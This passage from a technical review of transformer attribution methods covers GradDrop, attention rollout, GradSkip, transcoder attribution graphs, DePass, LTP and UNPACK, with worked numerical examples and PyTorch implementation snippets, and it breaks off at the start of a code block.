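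Each pass computes the derivatives of a model in which one layer can't respond to the change. The average of these derivatives doesn't correspond to any single intervention on the original model. It may still help identify a component whose effect is small only because a later layer compensates for it, since one of the passes keeps that layer from responding.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. It greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio above 1 means that the indirect effect opposes the direct one, and in the example above the ratio is 5. The three neurons they highlight had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons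 that have a direct effect. The first two ratios fit cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs no extra forward passes, but it needs L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 (about 18 for Pythia-12B) if the software reuses intermediate results. When Kramár and colleagues compared the total computation needed to find the most important components, this initial computation made AtP* look worse than attribution patching with only the QK fix when there were few further misses to correct.

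GradDrop's benefit also shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often remain visible on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair, but plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many pairs. They leave GradDrop out of the version for edges because it would take a lot of compute and edge scores already show much of the cancellation.

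Neither correction guarantees that every important component ranks near the top. Kramár and colleagues add a gradient-free check that patches random subsets of components. For each component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The check assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up, so strong interactions between them would make the bound less reliable.

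### How much relevance belongs to the skip connection

Methods that produce heatmaps over words or image patches pass scores back at each layer from every token to the tokens it attended to. They also need a rule for how much of each token's score stays with that token because of the skip connection.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used a fixed half. Their method, attention rollout, treats a layer as V + WV, where V contains the token vectors and W the attention weights averaged over the heads. The layer's matrix is then W + I, where I is the identity matrix. Rescaling its rows to sum to 1 gives

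A = ½W + ½I

Multiplying these matrices across all the layers gives each input token's share of the final representation. If a token gives ¼ of its attention to itself and ¾ to another token, its own share after one layer is ½ × ¼ + ½ = 0.625 and the other token's share is ½ × ¾ = 0.375.

Attention rollout replaces the network with a sequence of weighted averages. It leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and all derivatives, so its scores can't be negative and don't depend on which output the researcher wants to explain. It gives the attention heads and the residual connection a weight of one half each because the layer adds the two together, regardless of whether the heads' output is a large vector or almost zero.

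Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and correlated the resulting changes in the prediction with the tokens' rollout scores and raw attention weights. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. Rollout also combines attention across layers, so this result doesn't show that one half is the right share for the residual connection. In the first layer, where the methods differ only in that rollout adds the identity matrix, the correlation was 0.32 for rollout and 0.69 for raw attention, so the improvement in later layers seems to come from combining the layers.

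Some later methods for text models weight the attention matrix but still add the identity unchanged. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) multiply relevance by the gradient of the attention weights, average over the heads, set negative values to zero, add the identity, and multiply the results across layers. They don't rescale the rows, so the skip connection's share depends on the size of the attention entries. If those entries add up to 0.02 in a row, the skip connection makes up 1/1.02, or about 98%, of the row's total.

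Song and colleagues also block relevance through most of the heads. They keep a head if its strongest attention usually goes to a fixed relative position, such as the previous word, or if it follows one of four grammatical relations, such as subject to verb, more often than position alone would explain. They then rescale the remaining relevance to restore the original total. Because they select heads by what they attend to rather than by their effect on the output, a head that matters for another reason receives no relevance.

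Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, calculate the share from the data. Their method, GradSkip, captures each layer's output O_l and its gradient ∇O_l, and computes

β = Σ|∇O_l · O_l| / (Σ|∇O_l · O_l| + Σ|∇O_l · O_{l−1}|)

The products are entry by entry, and the sums run over all the image patches and all the entries of their vectors. A share β of the relevance goes back through the attention matrix, and the rest stays with the same patches:

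R_{l−1} = β·WᵀR_l + (1 − β)·R_l

In this formula, W is an attention matrix that gives a head more weight if its attention goes to patches with large gradients and if it concentrates on a few patches. In the two-token example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 would change the shares from 0.625 and 0.375 to 0.925 and 0.075.

The formula may not do what Buratti and colleagues intend. They say that a block that acts mostly as an identity should send most of its relevance through the skip connection, but they also describe O_l as the block's output. If that output includes the skip connection, a block that changes nothing has O_l = O_{l−1}, so β is ½, the same as in rollout. If the block adds a tenth of its input, β is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. Defining O_l as only what the block adds would give the intended behaviour, with β equal to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, in the same example.

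Each layer also has only one β for the whole image, although part of the motivation is that a block can change some patches a lot and others very little.

GradSkip nevertheless scored well in their tests. The table compares it with AttnLRP and with MUTEX, the strongest competitor overall, which masks parts of the image to see how the prediction changes. The tests used ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, on ImageNet images. Insertion–deletion measures how the output changes as pixels are added or removed in order of their scores. The violation test measures how often a score contradicts a feature's actual contribution. The pointing game checks whether the highest score falls on the labelled object.

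| Measure | GradSkip | MUTEX | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion–deletion, higher is better | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Violation test, lower is better | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Pointing game, higher is better | 0.868 | 0.861 | 0.484 |
| Billions of operations per image | 69 | 1,003 | 67 |

In the first two rows, removed pixels are replaced with the mean value. On DeiT-Base, a second model, GradSkip again had the best insertion–deletion scores on ImageNet, but MUTEX scored slightly higher on the pointing game (0.837 against 0.831). In a separate image segmentation test, the overlap between the highlighted region and the labelled object was 0.371 for GradSkip, 0.241 for MUTEX and 0.163 for AttnLRP.

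These results support GradSkip as a whole, but not its rule for the skip connection specifically. The ablation study and hyperparameter analysis vary how the method weights the heads. The insertion–deletion score falls from 0.45 to 0.35 with only the gradient criterion and to 0.33 with only the concentration criterion. Neither analysis compares the calculated β with a fixed value of one half, and attention rollout isn't among the competing methods. The improvement could therefore come entirely from the head weighting.

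### Reading the true gradient at each head

Researchers can also separate the heads without altering any derivative or choosing a share for the skip connection. Each head's output is already a separate vector before the residual addition, so they can read the gradient there. Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2023), in *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction*, do this with integrated gradients. If u_h is the output of head h and F is the model's output, the head's score is

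∫₀¹ ∂F/∂u_h · (du_h/dα) dα

where α runs from the baseline to the actual input.

As the heads' outputs move from their baseline values to their actual ones, the skip connection has to change too, because it carries the same layer's input. Wenzel and colleagues therefore draw a straight path at the embedding layer and let the network compute everything that follows. The heads' outputs then usually follow a curve rather than a straight line, and the skip connection stays consistent with them.

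For example, suppose the skip connection carries x, a head outputs u = 2x, and the later layers compute F = (x + u)². As x goes from 0 to 1, F rises from 0 to 9. Since ∂F/∂u = 2(x + u) = 6x and u changes twice as fast as x, the head's score is the integral of 12x from 0 to 1, which is 6. The skip connection gets the other 3. Holding the skip connection at 1 and moving only the head's output from 0 to 2 would raise F from 1 to 9, giving the head a score of 8. Holding the head's output at 2 and moving only the skip connection from 0 to 1 would raise F from 4 to 9, giving the skip connection a score of 5. These two scores add up to 13 rather than 9 because they count part of the change twice.

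With a curve, interchangeable units with equal values are no longer guaranteed to get equal scores. Wenzel and colleagues consider this unimportant for their purpose. The heads' scores also don't add up to the whole change in the output, because part of that change is attributed to the skip connection.

They applied the method to ProtBert, a transformer trained on protein sequences, which has 30 layers of 16 heads. They fine-tuned it to predict protein functions and locations, then compared each head's scores along the sequence with annotations from biological databases. For the label "membrane", several heads in different layers had positive total scores and scored significantly higher on the parts of proteins that cross the membrane. This held across many proteins after a correction for testing 480 heads. For the label "binding", no head's scores matched the annotated binding sites in this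 way, although some matched other known sequence patterns. These comparisons show that some heads' scores are biologically plausible, but they don't show that removing those heads would change the prediction.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients within a single layer to measure how much each token contributes to another token's next representation. It first computes each input token's share of a head's output, then each head's share of the change in the next representation, after the residual addition and the MLP. Multiplying the two shares and summing over the heads gives a score for each pair of tokens. When computing the heads' shares, *LIG* holds the skip connection at its actual value, as in the calculation that gave 8 in the example.

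To see whether the stages fit together, Suzuki and colleagues compared these scores with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once, using 1,700 sentences and BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers. The agreement depended mainly on the baseline for the attention stage. Switching between the two best baselines for the MLP stage changed the average distance by about 0.001. The smallest average distance was 0.214 when the whole-layer baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the token being explained, and 0.769 when the whole-layer baseline was zeros. They caution that distances from different whole-layer baselines aren't on the same scale, so the gap between these numbers doesn't measure how much worse the agreement is with zeros.

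The skip connection probably explains part of the difference. If the baseline is the explained token's own vector, that vector stays the same along the path, so the skip connection carries no change. With a baseline of zeros, the vector grows from zero to its full value. The whole-layer score includes the part of this change that goes through the skip connection, but the two-stage score omits it because it follows only the routes through the heads.

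## Changing the forward pass: replacement models and additive decompositions

Methods that alter the backward pass score the parts a network already has, such as tokens, heads and neurons. A neuron's score can be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Some researchers therefore rebuild the forward computation from other parts. They either train new components to replace the MLPs or split every vector in the network into labelled pieces.

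### Transcoders in place of MLPs

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It has many more units than it uses at any one time, and these units, called features, often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a variant called a cross-layer transcoder for two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

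a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

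A cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers, gives shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be wrong. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers, and if the original model does the same, the shorter graph does not show it.

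Substituting the predictions ŷ for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model that can run on its own, with attention computed as usual. Ameisen and colleagues found that its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. The mismatches arise partly because errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

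### Error nodes and linear edges

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers build a second version, the local replacement model. It fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original model on that prompt. For each MLP output, it also adds a constant, called an error node, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction. These error nodes make the activations and logits match the original model's exactly, however poor the transcoder is.

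These changes make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The input to a feature's JumpReLU is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, which is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs, error nodes and attention head outputs. With attention weights and normalization scales fixed, a head only multiplies its input by constant matrices. The MLPs' nonlinearities are gone, so the only ones left are the features' thresholds.

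The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ over layers ℓ of d_s,ℓᵀ · J_ℓ · e_t

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. J_ℓ carries the encoder vector back from the target's position to the source's. It is a matrix of derivatives computed on the original model with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales. Written out, it is a sum over every route through heads and skip connections, with each head contributing its attention weight times its value and output matrices.

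The edges account exactly for the input to a feature, but a large enough change in that input can still switch the feature on or off. Suppose a source has an activation of 2 and writes at two layers, where the products d·J·e are 0.5 and 0.25. Its edge to the target is 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. If another feature contributes −0.4, the embeddings 0.3 and an error node 0.1, the target's total input is also 1.5. This is above the target's threshold of 1, so its activation is 1.5. Halving the source lowers the input to 0.75, as the edge predicts, but this is below the threshold, so the target's activation falls to 0.

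The software runs one backward pass for each target feature or logit. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. By default, this step removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

### How much the graphs explain

To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale those entering each node to sum to 1, and multiply along every path to the output. Each path starts at a token embedding or at an error node, since error nodes have no inputs. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at embeddings. In their example graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" and the answer "telephone", this score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, the score was 0.37.

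A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit. It is the share of direct input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. For the same prompt, it was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the per-layer ones. The error can be far larger on an unusual prompt. When a user hid a request for malware in garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

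The researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they set the features for a final 6 to the negative of their usual values, the model answered 98 instead of 95. That answer is still about the right size, but it ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92, since 6 + 6 = 12.

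Broader tests gave similar results. Across 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in the graph in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between its influence on later features and how much those features changed. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

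These intervention tests are easier to pass than they look, because the researchers kept the attention weights fixed in the original model as well, which nearly guarantees that direct edges will hold. The tests can still refute a claim about a chain, for example that one feature activates a second, which then activates a third. In the case studies, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

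As in relevance propagation, fixing the attention weights hides why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the important step, in which a head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" without showing how the model identified the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

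One proposal is to split each attention score into one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. With 100 active features at each position, a single score in a single head has 10,000 terms. The later methods described below avoid these pairs by splitting one side at a time and holding the other at its full value.

### Carrying the parts of a vector forward

A second group of methods requires no training and keeps the network's own output. These methods label the parts of each vector by origin and follow them through the layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* cites two precursors from 2023. One is DecompX, in which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues represent the vector at each position as a sum with one part per input token. With the attention weights and normalisation scale held constant, attention and normalisation can be applied to each part separately. At an activation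 function f, DecompX multiplies every part by f(z)/z, where z is the whole input, so the parts still add up to f(z).

The other precursor, ALTI-Logit, comes from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* by Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues. It works in two stages. At each layer, it splits the heads' output at the last position into one vector per position they attended to, and takes the dot product of each with the unembedding vector of the predicted word. This gives the amount that each position added to the logit. But in later layers, the vector at a position already mixes information from several tokens. The second stage therefore estimates token j's share of position i in each earlier layer, in proportion to

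max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − yᵢ←ⱼ‖₁)

where yᵢ is the attention block's output, yᵢ←ⱼ is the part that came from j, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The shares at each position sum to 1, and the method multiplies them across layers as attention rollout does. If a position added 2 to the logit and its vector is 70% from one token and 30% from another, they get 1.4 and 0.6. DecompX carries whole vectors through every layer, while ALTI-Logit reduces them to shares that can't be negative. A token whose part works against the rest of the vector can therefore get no share at all.

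Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, extend the DecompX approach to parts of any kind, including heads, neurons and directions in the residual stream. They treat normalisation and attention in the same way but divide the output of the MLP by a different rule. For neuron k, let a_m be the dot product of the neuron's input weights with part m. That part receives the fraction

α_m = exp(a_m) / Σ over parts n of exp(a_n)

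of whatever the neuron writes to the stream.

Take two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, 4 and −1, and leave out normalisation. At the second position, the stream starts with a part of 0 from the first token and −1 from the second. A head with weights of ½ and ½ copies both values, adding 2 and −0.5, so the parts become 2 and −1.5 and the stream is 0.5. An MLP with one ReLU neuron, an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2 then writes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The fractions are

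e² / (e² + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.971 and e^−1.5 / (e² + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.029

so the final parts are 2.971 and −1.471. They add up to the output of 1.5.

DecompX would use the ratio f(z)/z = 0.5/0.5 = 1. The neuron would then contribute 4 for the first token and −3 for the second, making the final parts 6 and −4.5. The table compares both answers with the effect of setting each embedding to 0 while keeping the attention weights at ½.

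| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePass | 2.971 | −1.471 | 1.5 |
| DecompX's rule | 6 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| Fall in output if removed alone | 3 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

Both decompositions sum exactly to the output, but their scores differ by a factor of two or three. DePass's score is nearly right for the first token, and DecompX's is exactly right for the second. As with min(x₁, x₂), an exact sum doesn't guarantee that removing a part would change the output by that part's score. Hong and colleagues nevertheless present exact reconstruction as evidence of faithfulness.

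The softmax also never gives a token a fraction of zero. A third token whose part was 0 would still receive e⁰/8.6, or about 12%, of the neuron's output, and a hundred such tokens would together receive 93%. The formula therefore gives most of a neuron's output to irrelevant tokens if the prompt is long and no part has a large dot product with the neuron's weights.

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using factual questions and sentences like the Mary and John example. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by integrated gradients, gradient×input or attention rollout. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally, though attention-based ones did slightly better.

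They also used DePass to explain an internal direction instead of an output. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful hidden states, then used DePass to find which input tokens had pushed a state in that direction. In one test, false information in the prompt cut the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masks tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset; the exceptions were two Qwen models on TruthfulQA. This is stronger evidence than the exact sum because the researchers reran the model on the changed prompts.

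### Sending the target backward instead

DePass has to carry a separate vector for every part. This is manageable for the tokens in a short prompt but not for all the neurons in a large model, which it must process in batches. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP) starts from the other end. Once the network is linear, a part's contribution to a logit is the same whether the part moves forward to the unembedding vector or that vector moves back to the part. LTP therefore passes the unembedding vector t backward through each block:

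t_mid = t_next + g_MLP(t_next)

t = t_mid + g_heads(t_mid)

The functions g apply the linearised MLP and attention heads in reverse. The score of any vector x in the residual stream is its dot product with the vector t at that point. LTP treats the normalisation scales as constants and gives each route through a block its own weight.

| Route | What LTP holds constant | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
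| Value | Attention weights | ½ |
| Query | Keys and values | ¼ |
| Key | Queries and values | ¼ |
| Up-projection of a gated MLP | The gate's output | ½ |
| Gate of a gated MLP | The up-projection and the ratio SiLU(g)/g | ½ |

Unlike attribution graphs, LTP gives some credit to whatever determined the attention weights. Its equations for the query and key routes use the true softmax derivative, following AttnLRP, and its default weights are the ones the half rule would give. With these settings, the formulas appear to be the same as AttnLRP's when applied to a logit. The paper's main comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it can't show whether LTP improves on it.

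LTP needs one forward and one backward pass, no matter how many parts it scores. On Llama 3.1 8B and a set of reading-comprehension questions, LTP took 129 seconds, activation patching 5,371 and DePass 5,452. Peak memory was similar for all three.

In the token tests, the researchers replaced embeddings with zeros and measured the area between the curve for keeping the top tokens and the curve for removing them. LTP scored highest on all three datasets, although it narrowly beat average attention weights on reading comprehension, by 74.8 to 72.4. Its largest lead was on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. It scored 30.2 there, while DePass scored −15.8, which was worse than the 1.5 for a random ranking.

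LTP also agreed fairly well with activation patching. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary and John task, the correlation between the two was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. According to the paper, this is because roughly 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is not meaningful.

The best route weights depended on what was being scored. Token scores were most accurate with 50 to 70% of the weight on the value and up-projection routes, but head and neuron scores were most accurate with about 20%, so the default of 50% is a compromise. LTP's token scores also don't sum exactly to the logit, because the softmax rule loses relevance. On the paper's measure of this gap, LTP averaged 0.73 and gradient×input 1.01.

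### Attention and MLPs as lookups

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build one graph for heads, neurons and tokens by describing attention and MLPs in the same way. Both compare the residual stream with a set of keys, turn the scores into selection weights, and add up the selected values. In a head, the entries are the positions it can attend to. In an MLP, they are neurons, with input weights as keys and output weights as values. Their method, UNPACK, fixes the selection weights and normalisation scales at their values from one forward pass, then divides credit for the logit in two alternating steps.

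1. A component's credit goes to its entries, in proportion to how far each entry's selected value points in the direction of the component's output (or, at the start, of the target logit).
2. An entry's credit goes to the earlier components that built it. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its score. For a head, one third goes through the key, one third through the query and one third through the value.

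The steps repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings. The key and query branches carry credit for the attention pattern, and each path records which branch it took. In the "Aunt Sally" example, credit could flow through the key to whatever recorded that "Sally" followed "Aunt".

The division works on attention scores, not on the weights they produce. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 5 and 3, and one component contributes 2 to each. Without it, the scores would be 3 and 1, and the softmax would give the same weights. But the component still receives 2/5 of the first position's key credit. The credit calculation does not correct for this. Chen and colleagues do correct for it in a separate measure of how strongly two components interact, which uses only the variation in a component's contribution across positions.

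Dividing by a sum is also unstable when the terms nearly cancel, as with the epsilon rule. UNPACK keeps the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For terms of 100 and −99, it divides by 159.2 instead of 1 and gives shares of 0.628 and −0.622, which add up to less than 1% of the original credit instead of all of it. In a test on 15 prompts, removing this limit restored the exact sum but reduced the token ranking to chance. With the limit set anywhere from 0.2 upward, the ranking passed the test on every prompt.

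UNPACK needs one forward pass and no gradients, training or second prompt. The number of score calculations grows with the square of the number of layers. The number of paths grows so fast that the software drops any path with less than 0.001 of credit, but token scores don't depend on this cut-off.

Chen and colleagues checked the interaction scores by removing one component's output from the input to all later heads, or to all later MLPs, in five Pythia models. Within each layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the resulting loss of accuracy in predicting text was 0.72 to 0.86 for heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These scores come directly from the first split of the stream, so this test does not evaluate the repeated division of credit.

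One test compared UNPACK's paths in GPT-2 small with a known circuit for the Mary and John task. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found this circuit of 26 heads by patching individual edges, and had identified which heads feed which others and through which branch. UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better in the right branch. Heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the inputs to the queries of the heads that copy the answer, but tenth among the inputs to their keys. On ordinary text, UNPACK's token scores were better than AttnLRP's (0.085 against 0.066 on a measure like LTP's) and about equal to those of Information Flow Routes (0.084), a method that traces vector sizes backward through the stream.

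Those ranks leave out the first layer. When Chen and colleagues included it, its heads took many of the top places on most lists, and they stayed there on matched prompts in which no name was repeated, while the heads in the known circuit lost much of their credit. The first-layer heads seem to act like a bias, contributing to every prediction whether or not the task is present. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large contribution "need not imply that a component is causally necessary". Distinguishing large contributions from causally necessary ones required a second set of prompts. They had no such set for their other task, predicting a year later than one given in the sentence.

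## Implementation, memory and cost

Methods that alter the backward pass have to work within software that computes derivatives automatically. In PyTorch, the Python library behind most attribution tools, a programmer can change the derivatives by adding stop-gradients to the model's forward code, writing a custom function for one operation, or attaching a hook to a layer.

### Stop-gradients in the forward code

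The code below uses PyTorch's stop-gradient, `detach()`, to apply AttnLRP's rules to the parts of a transformer block. Here `@` is matrix multiplication, and `scale_grad` leaves a value unchanged but multiplies its gradient by c.

```python
def scale_grad(x, c):
    return x.detach() + c * (x - x.detach())

def rms_norm(x, gain, eps):
    r = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return gain * x / r.detach()

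def gated_mlp(x, W_gate, W_up, W_down):
    g = x @ W_gate
    act = g * torch.sigmoid(g).detach()          # SiLU
    return scale_grad(act * (x @ W_up), 0.5) @ W_down

def attention(q, k, v, mask):
    scores = scale_grad(q @ k.transpose(-2, -1), 0.5)
    scores = scores / q.shape[-1] ** 0.5 + mask
    weights = scores.softmax(-1)
    return scale_grad(weights @ v, 0.5)
```

With c = 0.5, `scale_grad` implements the half rule. The difference in its brackets is exactly zero, so the forward value doesn't change, even by a rounding error. Layer normalisation needs one more line to subtract the mean without a stop-gradient.

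Switching to constant attention weights means replacing the last line with `return weights.detach() @ v`. GIM's temperature rule needs two lines after the softmax:

```python
    soft = (scores / T).softmax(-1)
    weights = weights.detach() + T * (soft - soft.detach())
```

The T in front of the brackets cancels the 1/T in the derivative of the flatter softmax. Deleting the T gives the version of the rule that keeps the 1/T.

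After an ordinary backward pass through this code, multiplying any activation by its gradient gives its relevance. The code never divides by a unit's total z, whereas a direct implementation of the epsilon rule does. Arras and colleagues consider avoiding this division an advantage, because the stabiliser ε is somewhat arbitrary and distorts the scores most where z is small.

The same technique covers some rules that change the weights of a linear layer. For the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, Arras and colleagues compute a second total, z_pos, from the positive terms only, and replace the layer's output with

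`z_pos * (z / z_pos).detach()`

which equals z. In the earlier example with terms 6, −4 and 2, z is 4 and z_pos is 8, so the detached ratio is ½ and the first input gets 6 × ½ = 3, as the rule requires. The price is extra matrix multiplication to compute z_pos.

### Custom functions and hooks

A custom function pairs a forward computation with a backward one that the programmer writes by hand. For SiLU with the identity rule, it looks like this:

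```python
class SiLUIdentity(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, x):
        gate = torch.sigmoid(x)
        ctx.save_for_backward(gate)
        return x * gate

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad):
        (gate,) = ctx.saved_tensors
        return grad * gate
```

LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for the main AttnLRP library, has a similar example that saves SiLU(x)/(x + 10⁻¹⁰) instead of the sigmoid gate. The printed code stops with an error because it returns an undefined variable, `output`, instead of the computed SiLU value. The division also fails in 16-bit half precision when the input is exactly 0, because 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero and the result is 0/0. Saving the sigmoid avoids the division.

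A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when the forward or backward pass reaches a layer. It can replace the gradient without any change to the model's code. This one turns ordinary backpropagation into guided backpropagation:

```python
relu.register_full_backward_hook(
    lambda layer, grad_in, grad_out: (grad_in[0].clamp(min=0),))
```

The gradient that reaches the hook is already zero wherever the ReLU was off, and the hook then sets any negative values to zero. Stop-gradients can't do this second step, because they fix every multiplier during the forward pass, before the sign of the backward signal is known.

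Hooks of this kind attach only to operations that the model defines as separate layers. Model code usually writes the two attention products and the gate multiplication as plain expressions, so these hooks don't cover them. A hook can also use the wrong data if the model uses one ReLU object in two places. DeepLIFT needs the ReLU's input from the forward pass at each place, but a hook that stores one value per object keeps only the second input.

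| | Stop-gradient | Custom function | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change goes | The model's forward code | A new operation that the forward code calls | An existing layer, from outside |
| Rules it can express | Those with multipliers fixed in the forward pass | Any rule | Any rule, but only at separate layers |
| Common mistake | The rewritten code computes a different output | The hand-written derivative is wrong | Some operations keep their true derivatives |

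### The measured speed-up

Early relevance propagation libraries computed relevance explicitly at every layer. Zennit does this with hooks, and LXT originally replaced the backward function of every layer, including the linear ones. The stop-gradient version changes only the nonlinear operations and leaves the matrix multiplications to PyTorch's optimised code. Arras and colleagues credit Eberle and colleagues with first using this approach for relevance propagation, in 2023, and extended it to AttnLRP in the LRPx toolbox.

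LRPx ran faster than the early-2025 version of LXT in a test on the first 1,000 sentences of a grammar dataset, using Nvidia V100 and A100 GPUs and 32-bit numbers. The median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B, so LRPx took roughly a third to a half less time. Both programs make one forward and one backward pass, so the saving comes entirely from faster backward steps. The inputs were short, averaging 30 tokens for BERT and 11 for Llama across the dataset, so the speed-up could differ on long prompts.

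The comparison is also out of date, because LXT has since adopted the same formulation, with credit to Arras and colleagues. According to its documentation, LXT now makes changes only at the activation function, attention and normalisation.

Numerical precision seems to matter less than the choice of attribution method. Arras and colleagues computed most of their scores with 64-bit numbers and used a 16-bit format for their largest Llama model, but found that precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures.

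### Exposing heads and residual edges

Scoring tokens requires only the gradient at the embeddings. Scoring heads or edges requires values that ordinary model code computes but doesn't keep separate.

On the writing side, the researcher needs each head's output before the model adds the heads together. On the reading side, each query, key and value computation needs its own copy of the residual stream:

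```python
x_q, x_k, x_v = x.clone(), x.clone(), x.clone()
for copy in (x_q, x_k, x_v):
    copy.retain_grad()
```

PyTorch normally discards the gradients of intermediate values, and `retain_grad()` makes it keep them. Some models compute queries, keys and values with a single large matrix, which the programmer first has to split.

These copies separate the queries from the keys and values, but all the heads in the layer still share each copy. The software can instead compute the gradient for a single head from the gradient at its query vector. If the head computes q = nW_Q from the normalised stream n, the gradient at its own copy of n is the gradient at q multiplied by the transpose of W_Q. With the normalisation scale held constant, multiplying by the gain and dividing by the scale gives the gradient at that head's copy of the stream. The software therefore only has to store gradients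 at the queries, keys and values, which are much smaller than a full copy of the stream for every head.

Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, are GPU programs that compute the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum block by block without storing the full matrix of attention weights. This saves memory, but it makes some intermediate values unavailable, and a programmer can't insert a stop-gradient between the steps.

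Some rules work with a fused kernel anyway, because the programmer can apply them to its inputs. Detaching the queries and keys holds the attention weights constant. For AttnLRP, the half rule at the second product halves every gradient in the head, and the half rule at the first product halves the gradients of the queries and keys again. Everything in between is the true derivative. The following code therefore gives the same result as the longer attention function above:

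```python
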